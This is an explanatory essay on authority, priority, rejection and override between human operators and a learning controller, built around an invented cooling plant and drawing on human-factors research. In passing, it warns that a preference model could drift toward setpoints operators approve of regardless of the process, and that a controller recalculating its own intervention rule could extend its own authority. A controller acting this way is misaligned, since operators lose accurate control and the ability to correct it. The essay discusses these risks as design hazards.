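# Sharing an operator interface with a learning controller: authority, priority and override

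## The operator, the learning controller and the interface they share

In many industrial plants, a human operator and a computer run the same process through a shared interface of screens and controls. The operator supervises the process and can act on it. The computer holds temperatures, flows and pressures near chosen values, and in some designs it also decides part of what the operator sees. It is a learning controller if it uses data from the process or its operators to change how it controls the process or what it displays. Learning complicates the arrangement because the automation and the screens may later behave differently from what the operator learned in training. Most research on shared interfaces comes from process plants, nuclear control rooms, aircraft and robots, and most of the automation studied did not learn.

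### Supervisory control

In a water chiller, a sensor measures the water temperature, a controller compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or a compressor corrects the difference. Engineers call this a closed loop. In manual control, a person compares and corrects. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control as an arrangement in which a computer does this work while a person sets the starting conditions, watches, adjusts now and then, and receives information back. The report also includes a looser form, in which the computer combines raw data into displays and expands the operator's short commands into detailed control actions. In both forms the computer sits between the person and the process, and most of what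 a control-room operator knows about the plant has first passed through software.

In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, which dates from about 1985, Sheridan (2020) lists the supervisor's remaining tasks: planning, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring its execution, detecting and diagnosing failures, taking over when necessary, and learning from experience. In the last stage of the development he describes, one person supervises several processes at once, each with its own computer.

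### An invented cooling plant

The plant described here is invented, as are its numbers and incidents. It must supply water between 6 and 9 °C. Ordinary controllers, which do not learn, run the compressors, pumps and valves to hold the water at a setpoint. Every five minutes, a learning controller proposes a new setpoint. The operator has two screens and chooses the page on one of them. The display manager, which is part of the learning controller, normally chooses the page on the other.

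The learning controller has three modes. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it behaves and how it treats the operator's inputs.

- In *advise*, the proposal appears on a screen and nothing changes until the operator types in a setpoint.
- In *act with consent*, the controller applies its proposal once the operator accepts it.
- In *act alone*, it applies the new setpoint at once and displays what it has done.

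An operator who waits for a consent request while the controller is acting alone is experiencing mode confusion. The display manager works the same way in all three modes.

These modes go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles that gave rise to a widely used ten-step scale of automation. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints a simplified version in which the computer suggests one action at step four, carries it out if the human approves at step five, and at step seven acts first and must then inform the human. These three steps correspond to the cooling plant's three modes. The plant has no counterpart to step six, where a proposal takes effect unless somebody vetoes it in time.

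This scale measures only how much authority the machine has. To describe the degree of automation, Wickens, in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, combines that authority with how late in the work the machine has it, since automation can gather information, analyse it, select a decision or carry out an action. An operator running the cooling plant in *advise* may think of it as lightly automated because every setpoint goes through a person. But the display manager is already choosing, without the operator's approval, some of the evidence the operator uses to judge the advice.

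*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses "configuration" to mean a defined set of responsibilities for automation and crew. It distinguishes mode from level of automation because a change of mode may change only how a system does the same job. In the cooling plant, each mode has its own division of work, so a change of mode is also a change of configuration.

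### What the two parties share and what the controller learns

The operator and the controller share both the contents of a screen and the command to an actuator. An operator who notices a wrong page can replace it in a second, but a wrong setpoint warms or cools tonnes of water, and the effect continues after the setpoint is corrected.

The controller can also learn two models. Its process model predicts how the process will behave, and its preference model estimates which displays or actions an operator would choose. Either model can drive either output, as in these invented cases.

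| | Effect on the second screen | Effect on the setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Process model** | Shows the condenser page when it predicts rising condenser pressure | Lowers the setpoint before the afternoon load arrives |
| **Preference model** | Opens the trend page that night operators usually call up | Stops proposing setpoints above 8 °C because operators keep refusing them |

Plant measurements show whether the process model's predictions are right. If the model predicts 7.4 °C in five minutes and the thermometer then reads 8.1 °C, the prediction was wrong. Preferences have no equivalent test, because a record of past choices mixes good judgement, habit and mistakes without distinguishing them. The case at the bottom right of the table deserves the most suspicion, since a controller that learns to avoid refusals can drift towards setpoints that operators like, whether or not they suit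 the process. A display manager can drift in a similar way. If an operator shows fixation, keeping an interpretation after the evidence contradicts it, an accurate preference model will keep supplying the pages that fit that interpretation.

### Authority, priority, rejection and override

Four terms describe whose decision takes effect, and designers easily confuse them. An example from one afternoon at the cooling plant shows how they differ. The controller, which is in *act alone*, raises the setpoint from 7 to 8 °C because its process model predicts a falling load. In the same minute, a pump vibration alarm requests the second screen, just as the display manager is about to show a page on energy use there.

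*Authority* is the right to take an action or to change the configuration. The controller has authority to choose any setpoint between 6 and 9 °C but not to change its own mode. The operator has authority to do both, and keeps it even when not using it.

*Priority* is the rank that decides which of two competing requests gets the display or control. A party can have authority without having priority. For example, the display manager has the authority to choose the page on the second screen, but the alarm ranks higher and gets the screen when their requests compete.

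*Rejection* means refusing one proposal or switching off one component while the rest keeps working. Once the alarm clears, the energy page returns. The operator, still worried about the pump, switches off the display manager and picks the pump page by hand. The controller keeps choosing setpoints.

*Override* means taking control from automation that is acting, or replacing its command. The operator now distrusts the 8 °C setpoint as well and enters 6.5 °C, but the compressors have already slowed and the water has begun to warm. An override therefore starts with a process that is already changing, whereas refusing the same setpoint in *act with consent* would have left the plant as it was.

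A plant with a single large "manual" button offers override but not rejection, so its operator would have to take over the setpoint just to dismiss an unhelpful page. Some aircraft allow a partial intervention. In the "supervisory override" that Inagaki describes, a pilot who finds the autopilot's manoeuvre unsatisfactory adds control force to it while the autopilot stays engaged.

### Bainbridge's argument

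All of this assumes that the operator can still run the plant. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic reason for doubting it. She starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable. These designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary set of tasks that they could not think how to automate, with little support. Most of that work is watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

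Taking over requires manual and cognitive skills, and both fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. After years of only monitoring, an expert can lose this skill and be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall when it is used less often. Someone who has just taken over also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. A failure leaves no time for this and tends to require unusual actions, so the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

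Watching is hardly easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but somebody must then notice when the alarm is broken. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more variables, the operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

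Good control can hide a fault. If the condenser in the cooling plant slowly fouls, the controllers work the compressors harder and keep the water at 7 °C, so the temperature trend stays flat until the compressors reach their limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted the automation to monitor the variables for unusual movements and to make its own failures obvious. She also suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Where operators must check the details of a computer's decisions, she thought the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

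Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment and argues from earlier studies, in which the automation did not learn. Applying its argument to a learning controller is therefore an inference, though a small one. The operator of the cooling plant would lose practice with the plant and, after each round of learning, some of the knowledge of how the controller behaves. Bainbridge's last remedy also becomes harder to apply, because the method that operators are supposed to follow keeps changing.

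Later evidence mostly supports Bainbridge. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem larger, and extend it from automation to the discipline's other standard remedies, such as training and procedures. O'Hara and Higgins cite the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot stopped working, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, lost control. All 228 people aboard died. The same review describes a control system for a boiling water reactor with manual, advisory and automatic levels, similar to the cooling plant's modes. The system makes the handover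 that worried Bainbridge, reverting to manual when it detects an abnormal condition or a major change such as a reactor shutdown.

The loss may not be inevitable. Wickens, in Hancock and colleagues, cites 2010 work in which a higher degree of automation improved routine performance without necessarily making people worse at handling failures. He sees hints that clear displays help protect this ability, and thinks that training people to expect the unexpected may also help. An interface that stays intelligible may therefore be part of the remedy.

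### From fixed lists to adaptive aids

Inagaki describes three traditional methods of dividing work between people and machines. Designers could give each function to the better performer, as in the list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951, which credited humans with judgement and improvisation and machines with speed and repetition. They could automate everything possible and leave people the rest, which is the method Bainbridge criticised, or they could choose whichever was cheaper. All three methods fix the division of work at the design stage, but operators tire, and a task that suits a person in normal conditions may not suit the same person in an emergency.

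A more flexible approach, adaptive aiding, varies the computer's share of the work with the situation. It grew out of research on artificial intelligence in the cockpit that a University of Illinois group was doing for the US Air Force in 1974. The researchers found situations in which pilot and computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two courses conflicted. William Rouse later recalled the group asking why a task should belong only to the pilot or only to the computer when either could do it acceptably. Later writers mostly speak of adaptive automation, in which the configuration changes during operation in response to a trigger such as a command, an event or a measurement. In the adaptable kind, only the operator may make the change.

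Early experiments used simple triggers. In a 1979 study by Chu and Rouse, which Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling manually, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was on. Another experiment in her review suggests why the threshold should depend on load. People did better by hand when they had a single loop to control, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator.

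Rouse suggested in 1981 that a computer might identify which type of skill an operator was using and change the display to match, but Bainbridge noted that he did not say how. She also pointed out that nobody knew how much display changes outside operators' control would confuse them, a question that applies directly to the cooling plant's second screen. People need time to shift from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment themselves, and she assumed that they would also need time to adjust to a change of display.

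By the end of the 1980s, designers were building such displays and calling them "intelligent interfaces". Kolski, Tendjaoui and Millot (1992), in *A Process Method for the Design of "Intelligent" Man-Machine Interfaces*, describe one for a simulated power plant that is a clear forerunner of the display manager. It used 261 rules, grouped into separate sets, to determine what to show, when and how, based on the state of the plant, the severity of the situation, and the operator's task, requests and skill. In one abnormal situation, the interface displayed advice to a novice automatically but waited for an expert to ask. An algorithm had derived the rules from worked examples before the system ran, so the interface adapted to its operator but did not learn from that operator during use. The designers planned to compare it with an ordinary interface over a set of failure scenarios, but the paper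 was published before they had results, so Bainbridge's question about confusion remained unanswered.

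## Dividing the work and deciding who may change the division

The cooling plant's designers must decide which tasks to automate and how far, how many configurations the operator will encounter, how long each must last, what prompts a change, and who may make it. These choices affect one another. An extra configuration adds little burden if only the operator can select it, but more if a measurement can trigger it while the operator is looking at something else.

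### Which tasks to automate, and how far

*Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, by Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, examines one by one the criteria that reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already have for dividing work. Much like Fitts's list, the criteria favour machines for fast, repetitive or very precise work and people for judgement. Under these criteria, the ordinary controllers in the cooling plant would handle compressor speed, and the operator would decide whether a noisy pump can run until the night shift. The criteria do not show clearly who should choose the setpoint, because a decision made every five minutes is slow enough for a person but repetitive enough for a machine. Higgins and colleagues judged the criteria insufficient for reviewing a division of work that changes during operation.

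Designers can also split a task into stages and automate only some of them. According to Inagaki, a US National Research Council committee on air traffic control wanted heavy automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, with only a few decision aids. Pilots would carry out the decisions, mostly through their autopilots.

Some experimental evidence supports this split. In a 2005 study that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Kaber and colleagues automated separate stages of a simulated air traffic task for students, who also watched a gauge whenever they had attention to spare. When their gauge-watching fell below a threshold, which was taken as a sign of overload, the software switched the automation on. The automation helped more when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions.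 In Clamann's (2003) master's thesis at North Carolina State University, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, 40 novices given the same kind of task also did better with automated information gathering than with automated decisions. Kaber chaired the thesis committee, so the two results are weaker evidence than matching results from unrelated laboratories would be.

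Automation must also help with what the operator finds difficult. In *What to Automate* (2013), Taylor and colleagues had students drive a simulated ground vehicle while watching for threats and for changes on a map. O'Hara and Higgins report that automation matched to the task's mental demands improved performance, more so when it adapted to demand than when it stayed fixed. Mismatched automation helped much less and sometimes increased workload, which the researchers put down to distraction. Similarly, if an operator cannot keep up with forty trends on a hot afternoon, automatic setpoints would not help them notice the trend that matters.

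How far to automate is a separate question, because a degree of automation that suits normal operation may leave operators poorly prepared for a failure. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which O'Hara and Higgins discuss. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, and correlated the degree of automation with several outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Routine performance rose with the degree of automation (0.51), while manual performance after a failure fell (−0.34), as did situation awareness (−0.29). Workload also fell (−0.24), though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Manual performance after a failure suffers because people with less to do turn their attention elsewhere and lose track of the process.

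The losses seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to helping select an action. All three modes of the cooling plant go further than analysis, including *advise*, because a proposed setpoint is already a selected action. A controller that only forecast the water temperature would be limited to analysis, which seemed safer.

Two studies in the NRC review show how the losses arise. Lorenz and colleagues (2001) gave students a fault-management aid for a simulated environmental control system. At its lowest level the aid guided the search for a fault, at the middle level it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and at the highest level it carried out those actions unless the student objected within 45 seconds. The aid failed in 10% of trials. Students coped with these failures more consistently at the lowest level, partly because the higher levels had changed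 how they sampled information. Manzey and colleagues (2008) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system and found that performance improved with more automation, but that people followed wrong advice in about half of the cases where they could have done so. The rate was much the same whether the aid only diagnosed faults or also acted. Requiring the cooling plant's operator to type in the setpoint therefore does not ensure that the operator has checked it.

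Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested it. ("DOA" is the degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is the trade-off, named because taller trees fall further.) Jamieson and Skraaning went further in a response to Kaber, doubting that designers can predict performance in any reasonably complex system from such data. They would rather base design principles on studies of complex work itself.

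The laboratory results come largely from students. The simulator study is closer to a real control room, but the size of the trade-off in a working plant remains uncertain. A design that relies on the operator to recover manually should still consider the direction of the trade-off. A learning controller can also fail in a way these experiments hardly cover. It can keep running and proposing plausible setpoints after its process model has become slightly wrong.

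### How many configurations, and how long each lasts

The cooling plant's three modes allow six divisions of work, because the operator can switch off the display manager in any of them. Adding a forecast-only mode would raise the total to eight.

Designers can define configurations in advance or let operators assemble them during operation. According to O'Hara and Higgins, predefined configurations make responsibilities clear and let operators train for each one, but none may fit the situation exactly. Configurations assembled during operation fit better, they write, but require extra work, and training cannot cover every combination. Électricité de France took the second approach in FITNESS, a prototype that ran on a plant simulator and let operators choose how much of each procedure to automate as they worked. Its developers published no empirical evaluation.

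Giving operators more choice over how to use automation can help. Shaw and colleagues (2010) had students control three simulated unmanned aircraft. One group of trials allowed only manual control, another added scripts that carried out tasks such as targeting, and a third also offered full autonomy, with human approval for weapons. Students performed best with the most options, although their handling of an unexpected event did not differ significantly. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the trials with more options also offered more automation, so it is unclear which helped. However, research on aircraft has found that crews monitor mode changes poorly, often miss them, and are more likely to make errors with systems that have many modes.

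Moving between configurations may help operators understand the automation. Ryser (2003) trained future operators on a simulated methanol plant, some mostly under manual control, some mostly under high automation, and some at levels that varied from trial to trial. The group with varied training understood the role of the automation best. The levels did not change during a trial, so this result supports practising in every configuration more than switching between them during a task.

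Frequent switching between manual and automatic control can disrupt performance, depending on the task. Inagaki cites a 1995 experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which control of a tracking task alternated every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and excessively short cycles disrupted performance. Another team he cites, studying flight management, found no such deficit and even some faster reactions. Di Nocera and colleagues (2007) had students play Tetris, a game of fitting falling blocks together, while a display showing where each block would land turned on and off on a schedule. Changes in either direction disrupted the mental rotation that the game requires. Players did better after a change from manual to automatic when the game was hard, and after the reverse change when it was easy.

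If performance crosses a single fixed threshold every few seconds, the control system cycles, changing its configuration each time. Taylor and colleagues suggested a short delay, so that the configuration changes only if the new condition persists. Another remedy is to use separate thresholds for switching on and off. In the cooling plant, for example, the controller might start acting alone after eight alarms have gone unanswered for a minute, and return to asking for consent only when fewer than three have gone unanswered for ten minutes.

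A minimum duration for each configuration gives further protection. With a new setpoint every five minutes, a configuration that lasted four minutes could end before the operator had seen any proposals. Fifteen minutes would allow three proposals and some time for the water to respond. The minimum should apply only to automatic triggers, since an operator who wants control back cannot wait fifteen minutes.

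### What triggers a change

O'Hara and Higgins sort triggers into six classes. The table applies each to the cooling plant.

| Trigger | Example in the cooling plant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator command** | The operator selects *act alone* before starting a pump test | Adds work when the operator may be busiest |
| **Operator state** | Sensors indicate overload, and the controller starts acting alone | Signals fluctuate and differ between people |
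| **Operator performance** | Three consent requests in a row go unanswered | Detects trouble only after performance has dropped |
| **System state** | Condenser pressure nears its limit, and the controller returns to *advise* | Reflects the operator's workload only indirectly |
| **Event** | A pump trips, and the display manager opens the pump page | Works only for events the designers foresaw |
| **Hybrid** | Unanswered requests count only while the alarm rate is also high | Can be hard for the operator to predict |

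Events are the easiest triggers to build, because the plant's instruments usually detect them. Inagaki distinguishes three ways for a computer to respond to an event. Under emergency logic, it switches the automation on without asking. Under executive logic, it prepares everything and waits for a person to approve the last step. Under automated display logic, it takes over the less important display work so that the person can concentrate on what matters most. Inagaki rates the level of automation in automated display logic as high as that in emergency logic, since the computer judges which tasks are unimportant.

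The reactor company NuScale planned a display of this kind. When O'Hara and Higgins visited its designers in 2016, the unfinished design covered up to 12 reactors in one control room. After a reactor trip, the alarm system would automatically silence that unit's alarms, and the large overview display would rearrange itself according to the cause of the trip. The operator would not have to search for pages at a busy time, but the software's diagnosis of the cause would determine what the crew saw first.

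Measuring the operator is a more direct way to judge whether that person needs help now. Sebok and colleagues (2003) tested this idea with students doing a tracking task. One group received help when recordings of their brain activity indicated rising workload. Each member of a second group received help on the same schedule as someone in the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third group received it at random. The first group tracked better and felt less loaded than the others. Since all three groups received help, its timing must account for the difference.

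Performance triggers also have some support. In a 2009 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, students supervising unmanned vehicles had no help, constant help in recognising targets, or help only when their detection of changes on a map fell below a set level. They detected the most changes and reported the least workload when help depended on their performance. Situation awareness was higher with either kind of help than with none, but did not differ between the two. In experiments from 2011 and 2012, Calhoun and colleagues also found better performance with adaptive support than with fixed support, although the improvements in workload and situation awareness in the second experiment could have been due to chance.

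The experiment closest to the cooling plant case used a simulated cabin air system, where operators kept oxygen, temperature and humidity within limits. Ting and colleagues (2010) combined heart and brain recordings to choose among five degrees of automation. Their system improved performance on the main and secondary tasks and reduced the strain operators reported, compared with a system that responded to errors.

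Other results are less favourable. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) varied support with the number of targets on a display and found no significant effect on workload. In a follow-up, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that more automation helped at every level of demand, and that switching harmed performance when demand was high. Wilson and Russell (2007) reported a 50% improvement from help that depended on physiological measurements, but they compared it only with no help, so the improvement may have come from having any help. Most participants in these studies were students operating simulated vehicles. The results are fair evidence that well-timed help is better than badly timed help, but they provide little evidence about people who will work with the same controller for years.

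Speaking, emotion and the surroundings can all affect the physiological signals that sensors measure, and some operators will not want to be monitored all day. Even with perfect sensors, a threshold suited to an average operator can be wrong for somebody with plenty of capacity left and for somebody already near the limit. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended hybrid triggers to make up for the weaknesses of single measures.

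With a learning controller, designers must also define good operator performance carefully. Suppose the cooling plant's controller scored operators by how often they accepted its setpoints, and began acting alone when the score fell. An operator who correctly noticed an error in the process model would refuse several proposals and then lose the chance to refuse the next. A score based on water temperature, alarm response or unanswered requests avoids this problem because it does not treat agreement with the controller as competence.

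### Who may pull the trigger

Many researchers in aviation defend human-centred automation, the principle that the human operator has final authority over the machine. Applied strictly, it permits only adaptable automation, in which the operator makes any change to the division of work. Operators who order a change know that it has happened and usually know why, and they don't have to keep checking whether the computer has made one.

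The main objection, raised in 1988 by William Rouse, whose group had originated adaptive aiding, is that people need help most when they are least able to ask for it. He argued that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task with little or no aid. O'Hara and Higgins cite earlier work in which busy operators chose not to carry out such extra actions. Inagaki reports that Harris and colleagues found that tired people were also less likely to switch on automation they were supposed to use, and that leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload could change abruptly.

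Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had students supervise several autonomous vehicles with three levels of support. In one condition the students chose the level, and in the other the software changed it according to their performance. Students performed better and were more confident when they chose the level themselves, but their workload was higher. The researchers suggested that making the decision kept people involved and made the system more predictable.

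Li and colleagues (2013) compared four ways of dividing the work of moving a simulated robot arm: a fixed division, changes at the operator's command, changes triggered by performance, and a hybrid that allowed both kinds of change and let the operator override the automatic ones. The hybrid generally gave better performance and lower workload, and participants liked it best. When they had to choose between only commanded and only automatic changes, they preferred giving the command themselves because they felt more in control and the automatic changes had sometimes surprised and confused them.

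Another compromise is for the computer to ask before it changes the division of work. In Clamann's experiment, every participant who had automation worked both with a computer that suggested changes and with one that imposed them. They performed significantly better while the automation was running if the computer had suggested it. Clamann had expected suggestions to do harm when the automation analysed information or made decisions, because considering a suggestion takes mental effort, but found no evidence of this. An earlier experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, which Inagaki describes, likewise found a slight disadvantage when the computer switched automation on without approval. Both results favour asking when there is time for an answer.

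Delegation interfaces are designed to reduce the effort of giving the command itself. In Playbook, the best-known example, the operator works somewhat like a coach calling a practised play. The operator names a plan, adds any limits that matter, and leaves the software to work out the remaining steps. An operator with more time can specify more of those steps. The cooling plant could have a plan called "hot afternoon", which keeps the water below 7.5 °C, holds a standby pump ready and lets the controller act alone until six o'clock. The operator can then make one selection instead of several, and can still change a single limit.

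The scripts in Shaw and colleagues' aircraft experiment were a simple form of this, and operators used them flexibly. When something unexpected happened, they increased the automation of the unaffected work and took manual control of the rest. Retraining the controller may change the steps in a saved plan such as "hot afternoon" without changing its name, so the interface would have to show the operator which steps are new.

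Delegation also lets the operator give permission before the change is triggered. At the start of a shift, the operator might authorise the controller to begin acting alone automatically if three consent requests go unanswered. Because the operator agreed to this during a quiet period, they need not ask for help when they are busy. The change may still surprise an operator who does not remember the arrangement well six hours later.

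The nuclear industry has so far stayed with the cautious option. In nuclear plants and new plant designs, O'Hara and Higgins found only adaptive systems triggered by operator commands, and they did not expect other triggers in the near term.

### When a needed response is missing or wrong

Whether a machine may take control without permission matters most when the operator appears to have made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse two such cases with examples from driving. In the first, which O'Hara and Higgins call an alpha error, the situation requires a response and the computer detects none, as when the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not. In the second, a beta error, the person takes an action that does not fit the situation, such as starting to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind.

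A computer can intervene in four ways, which are easy to picture in the cooling plant.

- *Warning* tells the operator about the problem and changes nothing else. A message reports that nobody has responded to rising condenser pressure.
- *Resisting* makes an action harder but still possible. An operator who enters a doubtful setpoint has to hold a key down for five seconds to confirm it.
- *Blocking* prevents the action. The system refuses the setpoint, and the operator cannot insist.
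- *Acting* supplies the missing response. The controller reduces the load on a compressor itself.

For a missing response, the choice lies between warning and acting. The computer must judge correctly both that the situation is dangerous and that the driver is doing nothing. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in these two judgements are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

> chance that acting prevents the accident = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)
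>
> chance that a warning prevents it = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds in time)

With invented success rates of 97% and 98% for the two detections, a controller that acts by itself prevents about 95% of the accidents. If drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings, a controller that only warns them prevents about 76%. Acting can never prevent fewer of these accidents than warning, because a warning also depends on the driver responding in time.

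The risk of mistakes is a reason for the computer to warn the driver instead of braking. The computer is just as likely to brake needlessly as to warn needlessly, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning annoys the driver and reduces trust. The computer would make fewer mistakes if it waited for more information, but a later warning would leave the driver less time to respond, which further weakens the case for warnings.

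Wrong responses are harder to detect. To stop a lane change, the computer has to recognise the driver's intention early, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the manoeuvre is safe. Blocking prevents the most accidents because a warning or a stiffened steering wheel works only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre. Blocking also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because it prevents a safe manoeuvre.

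In the simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan report, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept blocked lane changes, even though blocking prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but dislike one that forbids what they want to do, and they suggest resistance as a compromise. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so acceptance of a real system could well be lower.

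Itoh and Inagaki (2014), whose experiment O'Hara and Higgins summarise, gave skilled drivers an alert, a stiffer steering wheel or a system that took over the steering. The takeover system was the most effective, but drivers liked it least. The stiffer wheel gave results similar to those of the alert, so a compromise that drivers accept may add little safety.

Sometimes a person's control inputs contradict each other but leave little doubt about what the person wants. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They immediately began to climb but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. A mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically would have completed the pilots' own action. Inagaki argues that it could have prevented the accident, and that it is hard to imagine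 a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together.

Few cases in the cooling plant would be so clear. The controller evaluates an operator's action with its process model, but the operator may know something the model does not include, for instance that a compressor will return from maintenance in ten minutes. A setpoint that is wrong according to the model may then be right. The case for letting the controller supply a missing response is therefore stronger than the case for letting it block an unusual one, and blocking is best limited to actions that no maintenance schedule or local knowledge could justify.

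### Working out the expected loss

The trade-off between missed responses and needless interventions can be calculated. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cooling plant's controller repeatedly checks whether the operator has missed a needed response, and that the operator has missed one in 1% of checks. The controller detects 95% of these cases and raises a false alert in 2% of the other checks.

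In 10,000 checks, the operator misses a response 100 times, and the controller detects 95 of these. In the other 9,900 checks, it raises 198 false alerts. Of the 293 alerts in total, 95 (32%) are genuine. Most alerts are false even though the detector sounds accurate, because missed responses are rare.

The controller should act when doing nothing would cost more on average than intervening. If *p* is the chance that an alert is genuine, and if acting always prevents the harm, the rule is:

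> act if *p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless intervention)

With *p* at 32%, acting is justified only if a miss is at least 2.1 times as bad as a needless intervention. Acting is clearly justified if a miss is ten times as bad, but not if the two are equally bad, since about two alerts in three are false.

The same calculation should include warnings. The next table uses penalties of 1 for a needless intervention, 10 for a miss and 0.1 for a needless warning, and the assumption that operators respond in time to 90% of genuine warnings.

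| Response to an alert | Average cost if the alert is genuine | Cost if it is false | Average cost per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 10 | 0 | 3.24 |
| **Warn** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| **Act** | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |

Warning and acting are both far better than doing nothing, and warning is better than acting as long as operators respond to more than about 81% of genuine warnings. If they respond to only half, the average loss from warning rises to 1.69, and the controller should act. A designer who compared acting only with doing nothing would have given the controller authority it did not need.

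The answer also depends on how often operators miss a needed response. If they miss one in 0.1% of checks instead of 1%, only about 4.5% of alerts are genuine, and acting is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a needless intervention, so a ratio of ten to one no longer justifies it. Retraining a learning controller can change its detection and false-alarm rates, and operators who get less practice because of it may miss more responses. The designers should therefore recalculate the rule from plant records after each retraining. If the controller recalculated it from its own estimates, it could extend its own authority.

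Who should have authority can change within a single event. Inagaki analysed the expected loss when an engine fails during take-off. Below a speed called V1, the crew should stop, and at or above it they should continue, but they have only one or two seconds to recognise the failure, decide and begin to act. Under his model, which allows for false alerts and hesitant pilots, the pilot should have authority while the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would spare pilots a step of interpretation, but in later experiments such improvements alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did.

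Most faults in a cooling plant leave minutes to respond, so the controller can warn first and act only if the operator does not. Similarly, an automatic ground-avoidance system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not react. This is step six of the ten-step scale, the veto step that the cooling plant lacks. In simulations of a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki found that step six completed the task sequence fastest, while step seven, the equivalent of *act alone*, imposed the least mental workload. But the students Lorenz and colleagues studied still had trouble when the aid failed, even though they had been able to veto its actions. If the cooling plant adopts step six for missed responses, its operators will still need practice at handling those faults without the controller's help.

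## Teaching the controller process trends and operator preferences

The cooling plant logs temperatures, flows, pressures and power every five minutes, and the process model is trained on these readings. A separate log, used to train the preference model, records the pages operators opened, the setpoints they typed, the proposals they accepted and the commands they replaced.

### Learning a process model

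Training takes many examples. Each pairs the plant's state and settings at one moment with what the instruments recorded over the following minutes. The program predicts the outcome of each example, measures its error and adjusts the model to reduce that error.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a controller of this kind, BCOOLER, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, used it to run the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward, and BCOOLER's reward rose as energy use fell. It chose new settings every five minutes, as the controller in the cooling plant does.

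BCOOLER's model had 62 inputs: 50 sensor readings and 12 settings that the controller could change, such as the chillers' water temperature and the number of pumps running. One of its 25 outputs was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest or lowest values that certain measurements would reach in that time, because the building managers had set limits on them. The objective was to minimise the squared error, with each output rescaled so that kilowatts and degrees counted alike:

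> loss = sum over the 25 outputs of the average of (predicted − recorded)²

To reduce the loss, the program repeatedly changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it:

> new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

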